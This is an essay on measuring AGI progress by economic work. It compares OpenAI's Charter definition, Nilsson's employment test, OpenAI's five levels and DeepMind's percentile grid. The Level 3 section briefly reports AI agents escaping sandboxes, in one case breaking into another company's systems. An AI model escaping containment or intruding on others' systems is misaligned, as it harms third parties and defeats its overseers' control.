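# Measuring Progress Toward AGI by the Work AI Systems Can Do

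## What does it mean to measure progress toward AGI by the work systems do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Researchers disagree about exactly where that threshold lies and how to tell when a system has crossed it. Some approaches measure the work a system can do. Societies already divide work into jobs, train people for them and judge whether they do them well, so jobs provide a more concrete standard for assessing a machine than the word "intelligence" does.

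The best-known definition of this kind comes from OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates the Charter to April 2018 and finds the wording unchanged since at least March 2019. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps AGI in the company's mission but offers no new definition.

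### What the Charter's definition leaves open

"Economically valuable work" ties AGI to what somebody pays for. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) credit the phrase with offering a yardstick but point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. Unpaid work is also a problem, because a parent at home does much the same things as a nanny but earns no wage. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers physical work. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not intend it to, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since companies close divisions for many reasons, and OpenAI's Charter makes no exception for physical jobs.

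"Humans" could mean average adults, working professionals or the best in the world. Most adults cannot read Japanese, so a system could beat the average adult at translating Japanese contracts and still be useless to a law firm. "Highly autonomous" also has no numerical threshold. If a system drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer then spends an hour correcting it, whoever is measuring progress has to decide how much of the finished contract to credit to the system.

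The definition does not include cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasting, distinguishes a human-level system at any price from one cheap enough to replace a person, and finds it hard to say how much time would separate the two.

A target set in terms of economic value also moves as machines improve, because the work they take over tends to get cheap and shrink as a share of the economy. At the start of the twentieth century, over 40% of American workers were in agriculture, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. A machine that could do all the farm work of 1900 would have gone a long way toward doing "most" of that year's jobs, but it would cover only a small share of today's.

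### Why people want stages

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

Some earlier milestones for machine intelligence turned out to be poor measures of it. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov,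 but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) notes that it could not apply that skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

Dividing the path to AGI into stages makes it possible to measure partial progress. People can describe what changed between last year's systems and this year's, and a regulator can attach a precaution to a particular stage without waiting for everyone to agree on what counts as the final one.

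The usual model is a standard for cars from SAE International (2019), an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full autonomy). At Levels 1 and 2, the system only helps a human driver. Since a 2021 revision, SAE has reserved the term "automated driving" for Levels 3 to 5 (Autovista24, *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation*, 2021). At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals for help. A Level 4 car doesn't need that person while it stays within its permitted conditions, such as one mapped district of a city, and a Level 5 car has no such restrictions.

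SAE International (2021) wrote the standard to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative" and based its definitions on function, so a Level 2 car is not considered a failed Level 4 car. Buyers, insurers and courts can use the label to determine who is supposed to be driving. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, said in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that since 2014 the industry had looked to the levels for citation in laws and regulations, which need precise language.

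Morris and colleagues name the SAE levels as their precedent for dividing up the path to AGI, and OpenAI's five levels have the same numbered form. The analogy is limited because the SAE levels cover one activity, driving, and rank how much of it the car takes over from the person, not how well the car drives. AGI involves thousands of activities, so anyone designing stages for it has to consider three quantities: performance (how well a system does a task), generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well) and autonomy (how far it works without human direction or correction).

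### The choices behind any set of stages

Whoever draws up the stages has to decide what counts as an achievement. Exam results are easy to check, but they are also easy to misread. Test designers build exams to tell people apart or to judge a human candidate's fitness for a task, and the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that such tests can mislead when the candidate is a machine. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also hold a phone conversation and remember last week's meeting, so examiners don't test for either, but nobody can assume that a machine that passes can do the same. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* argues that passing the bar does not make AI a lawyer. A stricter scheme would require a system to finish a piece of work that a client accepts, or to hold a job for months.

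The designer also needs to choose a comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A sample of all adults would set a much lower standard for specialist work.

The threshold, which comes next, sets how well the system must perform relative to the group, and on how much of the work. "Most" in the Charter could mean 51% or 95%. Two forecasters who agree on every technical fact could predict dates for AGI that are years apart because they read that word differently.

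The last choice is between measuring capability, which is what a system could do if someone used it, and measuring deployment, which is what people use it to do. Morris and colleagues argue for defining AGI by capability, because legal, ethical or social obstacles may keep a competent system out of use, and those obstacles reveal little about the technology. There is also a case for measuring deployment, since a firm that pays for a system month after month has tried it on problems that no test designer thought of.

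Employment figures, however, are a poor guide to capability. In the nineteenth century, power looms automated an estimated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The economist James Bessen found that the number of weaving jobs still rose because demand for the cheaper cloth grew so fast, as the Scholars Strategy Network recounts. Counting unemployed weavers would not have shown how much of the work the looms had automated.

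### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work. A job is the set of tasks and duties assigned to one worker, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs.

In an ordinary week, a paralegal at a small law firm looks up case law, summarises witness statements, drafts routine motions, files court papers on time, keeps the evidence in order and rings clients who have forgotten to send documents. Each of these is a task. Her job is all of them together, along with the duty to notice when something has gone wrong and take responsibility for it. Her occupation, paralegal, also includes people at large firms who review documents all day and never speak to a client.

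Task descriptions can be broad or narrow. According to the OECD volume, O*NET, the US Department of Labor's system for describing work, describes the same activity in both general and job-specific terms. Most chatbots can plausibly "gather information", but finding every outstanding debt secured on one house in one county's records is a much harder test of the same ability.

Estimates of how much work can be automated depend heavily on whether the unit is the job or the task. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Three years later an OECD study put the figure at 9%. The newsletter essay *Technology can automate tasks, not jobs* attributes the gap to definitions, since Frey and Osborne rated each of 702 occupations as a whole, while the OECD treated jobs as collections of tasks.

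Counting the tasks a system can do may give a very different result from counting the jobs it can do, even when both counts are accurate. In a hypothetical economy of ten jobs, each made of ten equal tasks, a system that can do nine of the ten tasks in every job can do 90% of the tasks but none of the whole jobs.

Some analysts treat a whole occupation as replaceable once software can perform more than a set percentage of its tasks. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this cut-off "somewhat arbitrary" and adds that every job has subtle, unnoticed parts. Task lists are unlikely to include those parts, so software that can perform every listed task could still leave some of the work undone.

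### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of scoring AI against a list of jobs is older than the Charter. In his 2005 *AI Magazine* article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test."

In Alan Turing's test, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, a human interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and with a computer pretending to be a person, and tries to tell which is the computer. Nilsson instead reasoned that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans do, and that the jobs people hold are a large and familiar sample of those things. In an extract from his article that the Foresight Institute reproduces, he suggests measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform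 acceptably.

Nilsson took his list of jobs from America's Job Bank, an employment database. Nilsson (2008), in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, puts its length at more than 1,500 jobs. His sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer, marriage and family counselor, security guard, dishwasher and roofer's helper. On a list of 1,500, machines that could do 300 of the jobs acceptably would score 20%. Taken literally, this score gives a geographer the same weight as a retail salesperson, although far more people work in retail sales. The list also includes many physical jobs, so the test requires more than AGI if AGI means the ability to do what people can do with their minds.

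Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all the jobs humans do. His answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Humans can do all of those jobs, so a human-level AI would have to be able to do them too.

Nilsson first wrote that programs must be able to perform the jobs, but he loosened the condition later in the article. As MIRI quotes him, he required only that "we have the capability to automate" a job, not that employers had actually automated it. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. Morris and colleagues also argued for measuring capability rather than deployment, nearly two decades later.

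The employment test has two clear advantages over Turing's. First, it measures useful abilities. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, explains in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that Nilsson cared whether a system can do the useful things people do, not whether it can fool anyone into thinking it is a person. Fooling people is often easy, and a program can get better at it without getting better at anything else. Second, its result is a fraction, so it can show partial progress. If AI systems can do 5% of jobs one year and 8% the next, the employment test shows the improvement, while a pass-or-fail test would show two failures.

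Fifteen hundred separate programs, each built for one job, would score 100% on this measure without any of them being general. Nilsson saw this problem and, in a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, argued against building special-purpose systems and for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs humans can perform. But we can't tell from the fraction alone whether researchers have followed his advice about what to build.

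Adams and colleagues, whose article grew out of a 2009 workshop on a roadmap to AGI, also adopted Nilsson's aim. They thought human intelligence varies so much that a comprehensive, fine-grained measure was practically impossible, and that a pragmatic high-level goal was the best the field could agree on. MIRI also leaned toward the employment test. It suggested drawing up a fixed list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and giving the exams to machines, much as an American truck driver must pass a written and a driving test. In the same essay, MIRI conceded that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams. The method would also have the same problem as other exams designed for people.

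*Digital Labor* objects that the test ignores unpaid and unnoticed work, including the human labour that keeps AI systems running. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the Charter's definition.

Nilsson's fraction is a single running score, but more recent authors have preferred named stages. Work-based schemes, such as OpenAI's five levels, define each stage by the kind of human work a system can do. Percentile-based schemes, such as Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, define it by the share of a human group that a system outperforms.

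## What are OpenAI's five levels, and how far up the first four are today's systems?

OpenAI's leaders showed staff a five-level scale of progress at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and it became public two days later, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Most of what outsiders know about the scale comes from Bloomberg's article *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, which relied mainly on a company spokesperson. Executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together, and OpenAI considered them "a work in progress". It planned to share them with investors and other outsiders, gather feedback and perhaps change them.

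The five levels are Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. The executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. At the same meeting, they demonstrated a GPT-4 research project that OpenAI thought showed some new, human-like reasoning skills. None of the press reports mentions a test for any level, so the company was judging its progress by its own interpretation of a few words.

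The list doesn't include AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 or at some future Level 6. The Decoder, an AI news site, matched the Charter's definition of AGI to Level 5. Goldman also suspected that "almost at Level 2" was convenient for the company, since it suggested that OpenAI was neither falling behind nor racing ahead.

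### The wording of the levels

The shortest definitions of the levels come from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* copied. Bloomberg's article describes some of the levels more fully. Altman gave another version in a November 2024 interview for *How To Build The Future* (2024), a series from Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run.

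| Level | OpenAI's document, in Axios | Bloomberg's article | Altman, in the Y Combinator interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Can interact with people in conversational language | Chatbots |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools | Reasoners |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user | Does longer tasks and asks people for help when it needs it |
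| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations | Explores a poorly understood phenomenon for a long time and figures it out, "like a scientist" |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same | The same kind of work at the scale of a whole company |

These differences could change whether a system qualifies. "Human-level problem-solving" doesn't specify which problems or which human. Bloomberg's version specifies a person with a doctorate, but only "basic" problems. It is also unclear who has to work without tools. In Bloomberg's sentence it is the human, but The Decoder's paraphrase could mean the software, which would rule out any score a model earned with a search engine or a calculator.

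At Level 3, booking one restaurant table counts as taking an action, but working for several days is much harder because an early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it.

Reports differ most on Level 4. The Decoder describes systems that make new inventions themselves, while a later Axios report describes systems that help to "discover new information". The Axios description is closer to a chatbot that gives a chemist a list of solvents, one of which rescues her experiment. The chatbot has aided an invention, but most people would say that the invention is hers.

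### OpenAI's claims about its own progress

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. A week later Altman said at a T-Mobile event that o1 was taking the company from the first level to the beginning of the second, as Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported. He added that Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". In the Y Combinator interview in November, he said of Level 2, "We think we got there earlier this year".

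The company's claims about agents followed in 2025. Dyos (2025) reported in January that OpenAI was about to release Operator, an agent that could write code and book travel. In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work" and that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. These two steps correspond to Levels 3 and 4, in that order. In November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* set expectations lower, with "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

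In 2026 OpenAI described its progress in other ways. In a July interview, Altman sorted AI products into three waves: chatbots, coding agents and, coming next, persistent agents that work on their own for long periods, like an employee or colleague. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, lists no separate wave for reasoners or innovators. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached a milestone named after a job, the "automated research intern". The same month Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" without placing GPT-6 Astra on any level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company may still use the five levels internally, but it seems to have stopped using them in public.

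### What a user can hand over

OpenAI's newest yardstick is a test score. In a post of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wants to measure this capability by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

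Unlike the five levels, perplexity gives an exact number. But a lawyer can't tell from a drop in perplexity from 10 to 8 whether she can leave the model to work on a contract overnight without supervision.

The levels are an attempt to answer her question. A chatbot replies to her questions, but she has to use the replies herself. A reasoner can take on a hard problem, but she still has to break her case into problems first. An agent can take the whole case file and return with the work days later. An innovator could take a legal question that nobody has yet answered. Her own work changes at each level, but a test score can rise a lot without changing it, for example if the model gets better at answering questions but still can't handle a file unsupervised.

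### Level 1: chatbots

By OpenAI's definition, ChatGPT was a Level 1 system from the day it came out in 2022. The Turing test is a stricter measure of conversation, and two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, have run controlled versions of it.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen had 500 participants chat for five minutes with either a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They judged real people to be human only 67% of the time.

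*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's own, harder design, with both a person and a program in every game. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, more often than they picked the actual person.

That result depended on instructions telling GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and without them its score fell to 36%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship when executives presented the levels, played without a persona and scored 21%, slightly below ELIZA, even though it is the better conversationalist. A chatbot that answers every question in tidy, well-informed paragraphs is holding a conversation, which is all Level 1 requires, but it does badly on a Turing test because it is easy to spot as a machine.

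More recently, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive in conversation than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. There is no longer serious dispute that today's systems have reached Level 1.

### Level 2: reasoners

OpenAI had direct evidence for its claim about o1. For *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it recruited people with doctorates to answer very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The experts scored about 70% and o1 scored 78%. OpenAI warned that this showed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects. Solving such problems is close to Bloomberg's wording of Level 2, by which o1 was a reasoner in 2024.

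Scores have since risen so far that a comparison with one doctorate holder makes little sense. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions from many disciplines, and someone with a doctorate in chemistry would struggle with most of it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The exam's makers have also issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, and *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5.

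Progress in mathematics was even faster. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that the best model would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September (Todd, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, October 2026).

"Human-level problem-solving" is a broader standard, because most problems that people are paid to solve aren't posed as exam questions. Someone has to notice which of forty findings matters, or that the client has asked for the wrong thing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings.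 So today's systems are far past the doctorate-level version of Level 2, but whether they meet the shorter version, "human-level problem-solving", is still arguable for work that comes without a clear question. Axios predicted this difficulty in 2024, when it wrote that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI itself.

### Level 3: agents

If an agent is any system that can take actions, Operator reached Level 3 in early 2025. Bloomberg's standard, that an agent can work for "several days", is more interesting, and engineers met it in 2026.

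The clearest case is Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than any engineer could write or even read closely. Sumner has a stake in how Claude is seen, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in 2025.

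The software company GitHub did something similar on a larger scale. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from Engineer's Codex (November 2026), says that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and guessed that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

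Both projects were well suited to AI agents. In a port, the old program already shows in detail what the new one should do, and engineers can run the two side by side to check that they behave alike. An agent that designs a new product for a client has no such reference. People also stayed involved throughout both projects. Altman's version of Level 3 allows for that, since his agents ask for help when they need it. But the Axios report from September 2024 describes Level 3 as AI that acts as "an independent agent", and a supervised port is weaker evidence of that kind of independence.

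OpenAI's internal figures show how much difference supervision makes. In September, the company announced that its AI research intern could carry out well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI used its own metrics. Two months later, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported how often agents succeed without help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

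The two statements are compatible because an agent can finish a task of several days when a person steers it and still fail at half of the half-day tasks it does alone. At 46%, though, a researcher who hands tasks over to the agent has to check all of its work.

Bloomberg's wording also requires the actions to be "on a user's behalf", but an agent that can work for a long time may still do things nobody asked for, as happened in two incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

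Agents have reached the several-day version of Level 3 in software when a person supervises them, but without supervision they are still unreliable on work that would take a person a morning.

### Level 4: innovators

If Level 4 only requires a system to aid in invention, its loosest wording, systems reached it almost as early as Level 2. At a Y Combinator hackathon for o1 in the autumn of 2024, a team from the startup Camfer built a program that started with an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, that wouldn't have flown, and kept adjusting it until it had a competitive amount of lift. Garry Tan, who was interviewing Altman, said that this sounded like Level 4. Altman replied that he had expected the step from Level 3 to Level 4 to need "medium-sized or larger new ideas", but that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him that existing models could produce a lot of innovation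 if people used them creatively. The airfoil fits the loose wording because o1 aided in the invention, while people chose the goal and built the software around the model.

The mathematics of 2026 meets a much higher standard. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Why would you ruin your career?*, from Live Science (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent running nonstop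 about a century.

How much people contributed is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If OpenAI is right, the agents both devised the plan and carried it out, whereas if Buckmaster is right, they carried out a plan that started elsewhere, which is still remarkable aid.

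On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which shows blowup with no outside force. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). The two mathematicians relied heavily on AI, and the division of labour is less contentious here because they used it to do what they probably couldn't have done as quickly alone. This case fits "AI that can aid in invention" almost perfectly.

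People appear to have played a smaller part in the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but researchers had suspected since the late 1970s that no similarly quick method exists for permanents, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

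On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of this, both with versions for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). AI wrote both proofs, so humans contributed mostly the question and the decades of theory around it.

Systems that "come up with new innovations", in Bloomberg's wording, exist at least in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a full year was four. A machine might find counterexamples by brute search, trying millions of cases, but they made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Some of the AI proofs also contain new ideas.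 Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. She said that OpenAI's October proof of it introduces a completely new construction, as Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*.

OpenAI's protein designs are more modest. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually left to specialised biology models. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five target molecules. *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026) reports that about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised models supplied some of the sequences and helped choose the candidates, and the designs were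 shown to work only in laboratory tests. A protein that binds its target would also need much more development to become a medicine. Still, nobody had designed these molecules before, so the result goes beyond the chemist's list of solvents.

A year earlier OpenAI had expected "very small discoveries" from 2026. Its forecast was much too low for mathematics and about right for proteins. One reason may be that an agent can use a proof checker to find out within minutes whether a step is valid, while a protein has to be tested in a laboratory.

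Altman's own version of an innovator is a scientist who starts with a phenomenon that people don't understand well and has to work out what to ask about it. By contrast, the Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP problems were already stated, with a precise standard for a correct answer, and the protein work started with its targets already chosen. OpenAI doesn't yet claim to have a system that can work out its own questions. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

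## How do percentile-based schemes such as Google DeepMind's work?

Percentile-based schemes start by specifying how well a system has to do the work and which people it has to match. A program at the 90th percentile of professional translators, for example, translates better than 90% of them. OpenAI's five levels name kinds of work, but they don't specify a standard of performance or a comparison group.

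The best-known percentile-based scheme is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023 and revised in September 2025. The revision renamed the fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but its ratings of real systems still date from September 2023.

### The grid of performance and generality

The scheme is a grid whose rows are levels of performance, from 0 to 5. Its two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

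| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculators | Human workers hired online through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None in 2023 |
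| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None in 2023; such a system would be an artificial superintelligence |

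The two columns solve a problem with Nilsson's employment test, on which 1,500 single-purpose programs could together score 100%. On the grid, a chess program stays in the narrow column no matter how well it plays.

A general system earns a rating when it performs at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging AGI. They also suggested that developers list each model's levels on different tasks in its documentation, so that users and policymakers can see how uneven its performance is.

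The comparison group changes partway up the scale. Level 1 (Emerging) compares a system with an unskilled person, while Levels 2 to 4 compare it with adults who have the relevant skill. Someone who has never studied Japanese can't translate any of a Japanese contract, so a program that gets a few sentences right is already Emerging. It stays at that level until it translates better than half of the people who know Japanese. Getting there could take years, and the rating wouldn't show any of the progress made in that time.

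It is easy to compare a system with people in general instead of skilled people. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2 is Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well, and under the scheme's own rule DALL-E 2 should be compared with people who can.

### Six principles, and the case against economic value

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

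1. Define AGI by what a system can do, not by how it does it. The system doesn't have to think the way people do, or be conscious.
2. Count both generality and performance. A chatbot that will discuss any subject but often gets the answer wrong is general without being good enough.
3. Require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. The cognitive tasks should include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
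4. Judge a system by its potential, not its deployment.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if those are harder to score automatically.
6. Mark out stages on the path to AGI, not just the endpoint.

Autonomy is not part of the grid, and has a separate table of its own.

The fourth principle, to prefer capability over deployment, separates this scheme most clearly from definitions based on jobs or money. Suppose one country's law requires a doctor to read every X-ray and its neighbour's doesn't. A definition based on deployment would rate the same X-ray-reading system differently in each country.

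There is also a safety argument against requiring AGI to be in wide use, because a developer would then have to release a system to find out whether it was AGI. Morris and colleagues would instead accept a demonstration that the system can do the tasks.

The same preference is partly why they argue against defining AGI by economic value, since a system usually has to be in use before it earns anything. Their other objection is that some abilities have no clear price, though they concede that prices may capture those abilities indirectly. For example, artistic creativity can produce books and films that sell, and emotional intelligence may help someone succeed as a chief executive.

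Potential is hard to measure, though, because it depends on who is using the system. Morris and colleagues point out that DALL-E 2 might be Expert in theory but only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write prompts that produced its best results, and skilled users were selling their prompts. They therefore want tests that approximate performance in ordinary use. Such tests partly measure the interface and the users, so potential is harder to separate from deployment than the fourth principle implies.

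Different definitions of AGI fit on different rows of the grid. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best chatbots were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues match this view to Level 1. They think Level 2, Competent AGI, best fits many existing definitions, including that of their co-author Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term "AGI". They match OpenAI's threshold, which they describe as labour replacement, to Level 4, Exceptional AGI.

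Level 4 seems too high for that. OpenAI's Charter requires systems to "outperform humans", and a Level 2 system that beat the median professional at most jobs would arguably meet that requirement. An employer who wants to replace an average accountant doesn't need software that is better than 99% of accountants, especially if the software is cheaper. Morris and colleagues themselves expect job displacement at Level 3, as machines become able to replace workers in more industries.

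### How a rating moves when the system doesn't

A system's rating depends heavily on the comparison group and on what "most" means. Suppose a laboratory tests one system on ten tasks and compares it with two groups of people.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults | Percentile among all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Solving calculus problems | 95 | 99 |
| Fixing a bug in a program | 93 | 99 |
| Writing a short essay | 92 | 95 |
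| Summarising a medical study | 91 | 98 |
| Drafting a contract | 70 | 99 |
| Translating from Japanese | 60 | 99 |
| Planning a week of deliveries | 55 | 80 |
| Spotting what is odd in a photograph | 40 | 45 |
| Learning a new card game by playing it | 30 | 30 |
| Remembering a client's preferences for a month | 5 | 5 |

If the comparison group is skilled adults and "most" means more than half, the system must reach a level's percentile on at least six of the ten tasks to qualify for that level. It reaches the 50th percentile on seven tasks but the 90th on only four, so it qualifies as Competent but not Expert.

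If we compare the system with all adults instead, it jumps to the 99th percentile on both tasks, because few people can read Japanese or draft a contract. It hasn't improved at either task, but it now reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks and counts as an Expert AGI.

If the comparison group is again skilled adults, but the scheme requires nine tasks out of ten, the system falls to Emerging because it reaches the 50th percentile on only seven. This assumes it at least matches an unskilled person on nine of the tasks.

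| Tasks required | Rating against skilled adults | Rating against all adults |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Competent | Expert |
| 7 of 10 | Competent | Competent |
| 9 of 10 | Emerging | Emerging |

If a rating requires *k* tasks, it depends only on the system's *k*th-best percentile. For example, when six tasks are required and the comparison group is skilled adults, the system's sixth-best result is Japanese translation, at the 60th percentile, so it is rated Competent. It would keep that rating even if it became the best in the world at calculus or could no longer remember its clients.

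### DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework

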